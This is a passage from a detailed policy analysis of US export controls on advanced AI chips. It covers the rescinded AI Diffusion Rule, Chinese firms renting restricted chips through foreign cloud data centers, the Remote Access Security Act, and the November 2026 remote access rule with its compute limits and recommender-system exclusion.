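Anthropic argued for keeping and strengthening the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that delay would give China "a window to smuggle chips via third countries". It also disputed that Chinese suppliers could fill the gap, citing an estimate that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so it had little to lose from the rule. But it was probably right about supply in 2025, when Huawei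 could not meet demand even in China. The senators' argument is stronger over ten years, because countries that expect American limits have time to help a rival grow.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS made the rule effective immediately but gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply. The exceptions were available from the first day, so for four months companies could use them while the worldwide license requirement was not yet binding.

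On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule, and instructed its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule "overly complex" and promised a simpler one. The older controls on China and most of the Middle East stayed in force.

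The simpler rule was delayed. BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether a press release could lawfully set it aside.

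The question was whether Commerce had to follow the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, so that Congress can vote to cancel it. Commerce argued that it had only begun the repeal and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to the Rescission* (May 2026) agreed that the repeal was unfinished, but found that the blanket refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a new rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

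GAO contrasted the case with a grace period for student loans, during which the government held off on penalties but borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing. Commerce was acting as if the exporters' duties no longer existed. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", an effect one would not expect from an internal staffing matter.

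The rule was still law, but the decision did not restart enforcement, which left companies to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions". The exceptions were the most confusing part. An exporter with an order for 1,000 H100s from Saudi Arabia needed a license under the older controls, which BIS said still applied, but not under the small-order exception, which was still printed in the regulations. An agency can promise not to punish people for ignoring a duty, but it is much less clear what it means to stop enforcing a permission.

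BIS ended the uncertainty on November 19, 2026, in the same document that set up its controls on remote access. According to Holland & Knight, it removed the worldwide license requirement, the exceptions for allies and small orders, the approved-operator programs and the control on weights. It kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the old allowance for small orders, although the old allowance limited what a buyer could import, while the new threshold limits what a data center may provide to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

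### Did the exceptions make the rule easier to defend?

The exceptions probably made it possible to publish the AI Diffusion Rule. Requiring a license for every H100 shipped to Tokyo or London would have overwhelmed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with applications and united the allies against the rule. After the rule was published, however, the exceptions became a liability.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the earlier controls as a simple line around China and a handful of other countries. The government could justify that line by pointing to the countries inside it. Under the new rule, it had to explain why Poland and Portugal were not among the exempted allies, and each omission insulted a government that had done nothing wrong. The exceptions also added much of the complexity that Nvidia and later BIS itself complained about, since a worldwide license requirement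 alone takes only a few lines.

More important, those who benefited from the exceptions had little reason to defend the rule. A buyer in Germany needed no license before January 2025 and would need none if the rule disappeared. Large cloud companies might gain on smaller rivals under the percentage limits, but they would have more freedom with no limits. Small buyers in the Middle East did stand to lose from repeal. But in the month BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the Trump administration appeared to be negotiating directly with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to press reports cited on Mondaq, and a bilateral deal could be worth far more than 1,700 chips a year.

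The timing also hurt the rule, because the Biden administration had only a week left to defend it and the Trump administration had political reasons to reject its predecessor's work. But the Trump administration kept the Biden-era controls on China, and it kept and later tightened a due diligence rule for chip factories that BIS had published in the same week as the Diffusion Rule. Those rules also burdened industry, but they did not require the government to tell most of the world's countries that they were in the second tier.

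## Cloud computing: why renting restricted chips stayed largely uncontrolled until late 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can still use one over the internet. It sends its data and code to a data center abroad, trains its model on the chips there, and downloads the finished model. US law did very little to stop this until November 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for chips that serve large Chinese customers in foreign data centers.

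### A service, not an export

The legal reason goes back to a letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote on January 13, 2009, almost fourteen years before the first controls on AI chips. A company had asked how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing, which it described as storing customers' data and running programs for them. BIS answered that the EAR did not cover this because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR mostly regulate the movement of items, and renting out a computer was a service.

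The company also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit, which would normally point to it as the exporter. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, and this customer was abroad. The provider was not the exporter either, unless it acted as the customer's agent. The output of an American data center could therefore leave the country without anyone counting as its exporter. BIS added that providers did not have to ask customers their nationality.

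Two limits remained. A provider that sends controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer is exporting them. Americans and American companies also need a license for any service that they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the company had told BIS that providers cannot see what programs their customers run. If so, they will rarely know what the programs are for.

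The letter also addressed APP, a license exception that allowed computers to be exported on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS had therefore already made limits on remote use a condition of exporting hardware. In the letter, it kept that condition for machines that a provider can tell apart, but waived it for clouds that spread each job over many machines, where nobody can tell which one a given user has reached. BIS gave a practical reason for this exemption, but that reason does not apply to a customer that rents the same racks of AI chips for years.

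BIS extended the doctrine twice. In 2011 it decided that cloud providers do not need export licenses for foreign IT staff who can access controlled data on their networks. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then applied the 2009 reasoning to software, concluding that a foreigner who runs a program on an American server without downloading it has not received an export. This held even for foreign governments using encryption software they would have needed a license to download. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. The law firm also stresses that each opinion answered one company's question about one set of facts. BIS never meant the opinions to be a complete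 set of rules for the cloud.

When BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, it regulated their shipment but did not change this doctrine. In 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained that controls based on items, end uses and end users all apply to goods, software and technology, so none of them covered the sale of computing time. CSET concluded that the EAR's only remaining tool was its restrictions on what "US persons" may do, which BIS could arguably extend to cloud services for China. But these restrictions would not cover a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American company, which is not a US person, and a foreign cloud company could escape them by taking Americans off its China sales team. No other country has an equivalent rule that would restrain American providers' competitors.

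CSET was looking for a way to regulate the cloud service, but BIS could instead have put conditions on who may use the chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, notes that BIS had this authority under both Biden and Trump and did not use it. In 2023 most chips bound for Southeast Asia needed no license, so BIS had none to attach conditions to, but it could have introduced a license requirement. Its January 2026 rule on H200s for China did include a condition on who may use the chips.

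### Three routes to the same chips

Chinese companies used the doctrine in different ways depending on where the chips were and who owned them.

Many Chinese customers rented chips from non-Chinese operators in third countries. Indonesian or Japanese companies imported the chips, usually without needing a license, and sold time on them to customers in China.

Renting chips inside the United States involved no export, so BIS had little power over it. A Chinese company could even own the data center. CSET gave the example of an Alibaba Cloud data center in Virginia, which could buy controlled chips freely.

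A Chinese company could also have an overseas subsidiary buy the chips and then use them from China, until BIS closed this route on November 17, 2023, when its license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent took effect worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule unintentionally put this requirement in doubt. In January 2025 it moved the requirement, for the more powerful chips, into the same section of the EAR as the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older one still applied.

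BIS answered a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, explains that the license requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and that BIS's refusal to enforce that rule had never covered it. A Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia had therefore needed a license for Nvidia's best chips all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS still had not said whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which matters for a joint venture between a Chinese company and a foreign one.

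NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the number of chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries in that year was unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites the South China Morning Post, whose single unnamed source thought the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticized the H200 licenses, called the lapse "a HUGE problem" and worried that subsidiaries could also order their own chips from TSMC.

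The high figure is open to some doubt. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a law firm's summary from May 2025, already listed the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad among the controls that BIS had not changed. A large exporter with careful lawyers would have taken a serious risk by ignoring the requirement.

BIS's May 2026 guidance let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. BIS thus maintained that the license requirement had never lapsed, but in effect exempted chips that had already been delivered without a license.

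### How much renting took place

The most detailed case involves INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips it used in November 2025. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold 32 server racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Aivres sold the racks for around $100 million to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which had already lined up INF Tech as a customer. The racks went into a data center in Jakarta, and INF Tech used them from China.

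If each chip matches the B200's TPP of about 36,000, the racks total roughly 83 million TPP, equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. That is two and a half times the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. That became less certain a year later, when BIS claimed that an older control already covered chips whose primary remote user was Chinese. BIS used "primary" to mean a user that takes more than half of a data center's computing power, WilmerHale reports. Indosat reportedly bought the servers with INF Tech in mind. If INF Tech took more than half of that data center's capacity, BIS could now argue that Aivres had needed a license.

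Alibaba and ByteDance are far bigger users, but the public evidence about them is vaguer. TechSpot, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese companies steadily moved AI training to Southeast Asia after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators whose data centers used Nvidia A100- and H100-family chips. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way. Neither account gives the number of chips.

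Tan reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s. Those chips have the arithmetic power of about 34,000 H100s, more than six times what INF Tech rented. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought, though not necessarily obtained, restricted technology through foreign clouds.

The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data instead of sending it over a network. They planned to build models in local data centers and take them home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking the story, so at that point the Journal was the only source for it.

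The evidence that Chinese companies rent chips is weakest for the United States itself. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report in The Information that ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, the American cloud company. It attributes a similar claim about China Telecom and other cloud providers to two anonymous sources, and gives no chip numbers or contract values. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent in the United States, but that much less is known about it.

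Estimates of how much US computing power China rents through the cloud vary. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis in the newsletter The Substrate based on press reports and company filings, estimates about 670,000 H100-equivalents if the reports are accurate. It also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that produced about 1 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that the lower number would raise China's computing power by about 60 percent.

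INF Tech and Tencent together account for about 6 percent of the estimated 670,000, so most of the estimate depends on deals with less public detail, and some of the capacity may not be running yet. Still, the estimate is about three-quarters of the number of AI chips that BIS approved for sale to China in the six months to May 2026, few of which reached Chinese data centers. If the true figure is at least half the estimate, renting helped Chinese developers more in 2026 than the licensed sales that were so heavily debated in Washington.

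### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* explains that each provider would have had to set up a "Customer Identification Program", with procedures for verifying identities and keeping records, and report on it to Commerce. Providers would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

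The proposal appears never to have become a binding rule. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, written after the January 2026 House vote, still called for such a system and noted that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed one. A ban on Chinese renters cannot work without identifying customers, although identification alone does not stop them from renting. The proposal would also have missed some of the biggest cases, such as Indosat, which bought its own servers and rented them out rather than reselling an American company's cloud.

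BIS next tried a warning, in a policy statement published the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The statement addressed training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Mondaq, BIS said that supplying chips or services to a data center for this purpose was a "red flag" that the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained models for such customers could be added to the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, if the models could support those uses.

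A red flag obliges a seller to ask questions, but the seller may go ahead if the answers are credible. INF Tech would have cited financial and health research. Tencent signed its Japanese contract seven months after the statement, which suggests that the warning worried neither party.

Congress, meanwhile, considered legislation on BIS's authority. The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not. Representative Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a narrower version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025.

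Both texts would add "remote access" to the list of things that the export control statute lets the government regulate, but they define it differently:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of companies based there or owned from there, and of people under those governments' jurisdiction |
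| Access to what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what means | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Only "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources |
| Risk the Commerce Secretary must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |

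The House definition would give BIS power over much ordinary online business, since most items under US jurisdiction are not sensitive. The Senate definition is too narrow. IAPS points out that a Chinese developer could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only the data and the model. IAPS wants the Senate to include such platforms but keep the limit to items on the control list. The Senate's risk test could also be hard to meet. Its examples include models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human control, and a startup building financial software would not obviously meet it. The Senate authority would lapse after ten years.

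Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) summarized the House bill as a prohibition on remote access without a license. Latham & Watkins read the bill as only giving BIS the power to control remote access, which BIS would then have to use by writing rules on the items, users and licenses involved. The Act would not have changed anything for INF Tech on the day the president signed it.

The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act went to the Banking Committee and stayed there, even though BIS had urged Congress to pass the Act, according to WilmerHale. Tan reports resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments that dislike such broad American power over an international service. In early December 2026 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,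 chip sales* does not name the Act among them. If the outgoing Congress ends without passing the Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Senator Dave McCormick, one of those sponsors, argued for the Act by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. His claim was too broad when applied to foreign data centers, but it gave Congress a reason to pass a bill and BIS a reason to wait for one.

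### Was there a case for leaving the cloud open?

Tan suggests that the US government may have left the gap on purpose. One possible reason is that it can monitor how rented chips are used. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese lab that trains on Oracle's machines may be revealing its models' capabilities to American agencies. Providers generally say they do not look at what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so.

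This is a serious argument for tolerating rentals in the United States. It does not apply in Jakarta, where an Indonesian company runs the machines, and Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries for this reason. The argument also fits poorly with the fate of the customer-identification proposal, because a government that wanted to learn from Chinese renters would at least have wanted a list of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that estimates vary so much that the United States needs some such scheme just to know what China is using.

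The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, but a seller cannot cut off access to a chip already in Shenzhen. Some defenders of open access therefore want to save this power for a crisis, since Washington can use it only once. But the engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia meant to take their finished models home, and a cutoff the next week would not have affected those models. It would have stopped the next training run and any service that still depended on foreign chips, which is useful, but much less so than the argument assumes. The threat of a cutoff also works only if the government has clear legal power to carry it out, which is a reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act even if BIS never uses that power.

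A ban would also badly hurt the owners of Southeast Asia's data centers, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Tan cites a projection that the region's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The effect on Nvidia is less clear while advanced chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has sold out its most advanced production through 2028, so another buyer would probably have taken the chips that Indosat bought.

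Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps developers on American technology, and the same argument applies to renting them. The move offshore after April 2025 gives this some support, because companies that lost the H20 looked for Nvidia chips abroad when they might have switched to Huawei. But as with the H200, renting probably added more to China's computing power than it took from Huawei's sales, because Huawei's output is limited. Tan raises the related concern that data centers in Southeast Asia would switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. He concedes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips for export, so this is a concern for later in the decade.

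A more practical objection is that nobody can reliably tell who is renting. Shell companies can hide a customer's owner, a virtual private network can hide the customer's location, and a developer can split a training run among several data centers so no single provider sees its size. BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, so the checking would fall to the cloud companies. CSET similarly warned in 2023 that providers were not required to know where their customers were or which chips they used.

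None of the companies in the documented cases hid its identity, however. Indosat knew its customer before it bought the servers, and a provider signing a $1.2 billion contract would know who its customer was. These customers were open partly because renting the chips was legal, so they had no reason to use shell companies, and a ban would lead some of them to hide. But training a large model takes thousands of chips for months, and few cloud providers would fail to notice a customer of that size. A rule aimed only at very large customers, which Tan also suggests, would avoid most of the difficulty of identifying customers.

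China could also retaliate against new controls. After the United States extended its blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, though American tariffs were part of the reason. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce. This reason for restraint has the least to do with how the cloud works, since it applies equally to any new control that Beijing dislikes.

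Supporters of control argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip while allowing the sale of its computing power. Lawler called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Tan mostly agrees, except about weapons that must carry their own computers and battlefield decisions, where a distant data center is of little use. Rented chips are good enough for training models and analyzing intelligence. Access to them also weakens Washington's position when it offers to license chips such as the H200, because a Chinese company that can rent a B200 in Japan has less need for an older chip at home.

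Tan doubts, though, that individual renters matter very much. He writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing frontier model, but that a company would need orders of magnitude more to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but DeepSeek trained V3 on far fewer chips than that, and a company with Tencent's 15,000 would be far less constrained. The documented cases give less support to the military argument. They show commercial companies building commercial products, and the best evidence of anything else is that some state-linked bodies asked for access.

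CSET advised against controlling cloud computing in April 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the H800 to China without a license and Chinese data rules gave companies a reason to train models in China. It also warned that renting chips abroad might become common if the gap between foreign and Chinese chips grew. BIS widened that gap in October 2023 and again in April 2025, without restricting rentals either time.

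By 2026 the case for leaving rentals uncontrolled was much stronger for American data centers than for foreign ones, because the US government can monitor data centers at home but has to guess what happens in those abroad. Tan recommends closing off both at the same time, since a company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia will consider renting them in Virginia. In November 2026 BIS acted only on rentals from foreign data centers.

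## The remote access rule of November 2026 and what it leaves out

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It makes permission to send advanced chips to a foreign data center depend on who will use them over the network. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, cites the danger that rented chips could train or run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It refers to "Super Intelligence" chips throughout, following an executive order that substitutes that term for "artificial intelligence".

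### From the chip seller to the final user

If Aivres, the Silicon Valley server maker, wanted to repeat its sale of 2,300 Blackwell chips to Indosat for the Shanghai startup INF Tech, it would now need a license under § 744.24, a new end-use control in the EAR. The control covers advanced chips, and servers that contain them, if the seller has "knowledge" that they are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. INF Tech's racks came to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit. According to National Law Review (2026), no license exception applies, and BIS decides applications case by case.

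Aivres could not avoid the requirement by not asking who would rent the servers. BIS expects a seller to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and to be able to produce that information. If the data center does not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

These checks go further than the license requirement. They must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the embargoed countries, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through spinoffs and restructurings. The checks would reveal a 30 percent Chinese stake in a Singapore startup with a local parent, but that stake alone would not seem to trigger the license requirement. Jones Day describes the requirement more broadly, as covering companies that people or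 entities in those countries own or control. Many startups with Chinese founders or investors could need a license under Jones Day's reading but not under the narrower one.

INF Tech also could not avoid the license requirement by hiring a Singaporean lab to rent the chips. Holland & Knight explain that the requirement also applies if the seller has reason to know that a non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company, taking part in such training, or providing models to a Chinese company. Read literally, the last condition could cover a European developer that rents a large cluster for its worldwide business and has a Chinese airline among its customers. BIS probably did not have that case in mind, but a cautious supplier would have to ask about it.

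The control still applies after delivery. If Indosat bought the servers for Indonesian customers and later rented more than 12 million TPP to INF Tech, BIS would treat the change as a new transfer that needs a license. The same would apply to a company that bought the servers secondhand and had no part in the original export. A seller that ships without a license must therefore warn the recipient that such a change needs BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

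### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Tencent's Japanese supplier is an obvious candidate for this requirement, because the 15,000 B200s in that contract total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit.

The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. The chips have already arrived and the customer has not changed, so nobody is exporting or transferring anything. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. The penalty BIS threatens concerns later shipments, so it is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a much weaker one to an operator that plans to keep its current servers until they wear out.

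Operators must also have the license by the deadline, so applying on time may not be enough if BIS is slow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says BIS left important questions open about which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. It also says existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need. For example, an operator that signed a seven-year contract in 2025 may have no right to ask its customer who else uses the chips.

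### How much computing power fits under the limit

A data center can provide up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies without a license under § 744.24. That limit allows 757 H100s, 333 B200s or four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

Because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, the limit converts into the same number of operations for any chip. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, it allows:

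12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

Large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of their chips' peak speed. At that rate, a cluster at the limit could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. With 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, it could perform up to twice as many.

The table shows how long a cluster at the limit would take to match some known training runs at 16 bits. OpenAI and Meta published the compute figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, and the research group Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's. The figure for DeepSeek V3 follows from the model's published size and amount of training data.

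| Model or threshold | Training compute (operations) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 12 days |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | more than 10 years |

Developers rarely train a model for more than a few months, since better methods and chips would overtake it. The limit therefore allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power from one data center to train something like DeepSeek V3, which was impressive in late 2024 but is far behind the best models of late 2026. For training new frontier models, the limit looks reasonably strict.

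The limit is much looser for running models than for training them. BIS says it wants to keep chips from being used at a scale that can train or run advanced models, but running a model takes far less computing power than training it. By the simplified arithmetic used earlier for the H20, a cluster at the limit could produce about a million tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, even at 10 percent of its peak speed, which is enough to serve a great many users. The same cluster could also adapt existing models or run the small experiments that precede a large training run.

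### Splitting a rental among several data centers

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. A cloud company that moves jobs automatically between Johor and Batam would probably have to count the two sites together. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

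If ByteDance rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies, none of the ten would exceed the limit, and their data centers would not ordinarily be linked. ByteDance would then have 7,000 H100s, more than three times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. It could try to join them over the internet for a single training run, but the connections would be slow. BIS might then argue that ByteDance had linked the data centers itself, though the suppliers might not know about one another. Splitting the chips across sites would hardly matter for running finished models, because each site could serve its own users.

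It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as access for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track computing power by customer group. A data center that rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese startups would exceed a combined limit but stay well below a limit for each customer. If the limit is combined, the rule is strict with a data center that has many small Chinese customers and lenient with one large customer that divides its business among several data centers.

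The rule lets BIS respond to splitting by notifying individual companies that they need a license for particular shipments, but BIS would first have to discover the pattern. The customer checks produce some relevant records, but each seller keeps its own, so BIS would have to compare several sellers' records to see that they share a customer.

A license may still be required below 12 million TPP, because § 744.23, the older control that BIS now applies to chips with a primarily Chinese remote user, has no minimum size. On BIS's reading, a seller supplying 500 H100s to a small data center that will rent 300 of them to Alibaba needs a license, although 300 H100s come to less than 5 million TPP.

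### Recommendation systems

BIS excluded computing power that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video in a social media app or the products on a shop's front page. The definition quoted by Holland & Knight requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content, and to base its choices on users' behavior, their past transactions or the attributes of the items. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that a system incorporating a model capable of generating new content does not qualify either.

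To rely on the exclusion, the supplier must file a report with BIS that includes, according to Katten, the customer's identity, the total TPP provided and the checks the supplier carried out. Katten also found an apparent contradiction between the rule's introduction, which lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a license, and the regulation itself, which exempts them. The regulation should carry more weight than its introduction, but Katten still advise companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

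The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's summary that it excluded these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The summary does not mention anyone who asked for the exclusion. ByteDance, Alibaba and the foreign data centers that host them clearly benefit, but that does not show that any of them lobbied for it.

BIS's reason makes sense for the software, since a program that recommends shoes is not much use for designing weapons. But the exclusion applies to chips, which can run other programs. None of the conditions that Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten describe limits how many chips a company may rent this way. If ByteDance rented 20,000 H100s for recommendations but used them for one month to train a language model, at 40 percent of peak speed they would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the estimated amount used to train GPT-4.

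The report to BIS would not reveal this, because it records what the supplier learned from the data center, and the data center relies largely on what the customer said. Someone would have to look at what the machines are doing to check the customer's claim.

The cloud operator is in the best position to check whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a large language model. Recommender systems typically keep very large tables of users and items in memory and do comparatively little arithmetic with each entry. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and produces heavy, regular traffic between them. An operator that measured power use and network traffic could distinguish the two without reading the customer's data. It could also put the recommender system on separate machines and control which programs run there, which would be more reliable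 than searching for suspicious patterns.

Both methods have limits. Companies train their recommender systems as well as run them, so a long period of heavy use proves little by itself. Some newer recommenders are built on language models, which makes their activity harder to distinguish from other AI work and raises doubts about whether they qualify for the exclusion. A customer could also switch the chips to other work only at night, when fewer people are shopping or watching videos. BIS could still make monitoring by the operator a condition of the exclusion. Without that condition, BIS would mostly rely on customers' promises to use the chips "exclusively" as the rule requires, and it could punish violations only if it discovered them.

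### American companies and American data centers

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert chips to China. The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so Amazon can import chips for its own data center in Malaysia without the license a Malaysian competitor would need. Holland & Knight reports that a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates exempts only transactions between certain preapproved companies.

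The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports. By the first business day of the next month, the exporter must tell BIS who took part in each transaction, who their ultimate parents are, where the chips went, and their type, number and computing power. The reports should give BIS a good count of the chips American companies hold in the five countries, but exporters do not seem to have to list the customers who rent those chips.

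Section 744.24 also applies to American companies. Amazon would need a license to rent ByteDance 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, just as Indosat would. The lighter treatment of American companies makes some sense as far as diversion is concerned, since they have more to lose from a violation and US authorities can reach them more easily. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which may have to wait for a license each time they expand. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

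The new control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, according to National Law Review, so it does not cover data centers in the United States. That gap existed before the rule but matters more now. A Chinese company may be able to rent computing power in the United States from the same American cloud company that served it in Malaysia.

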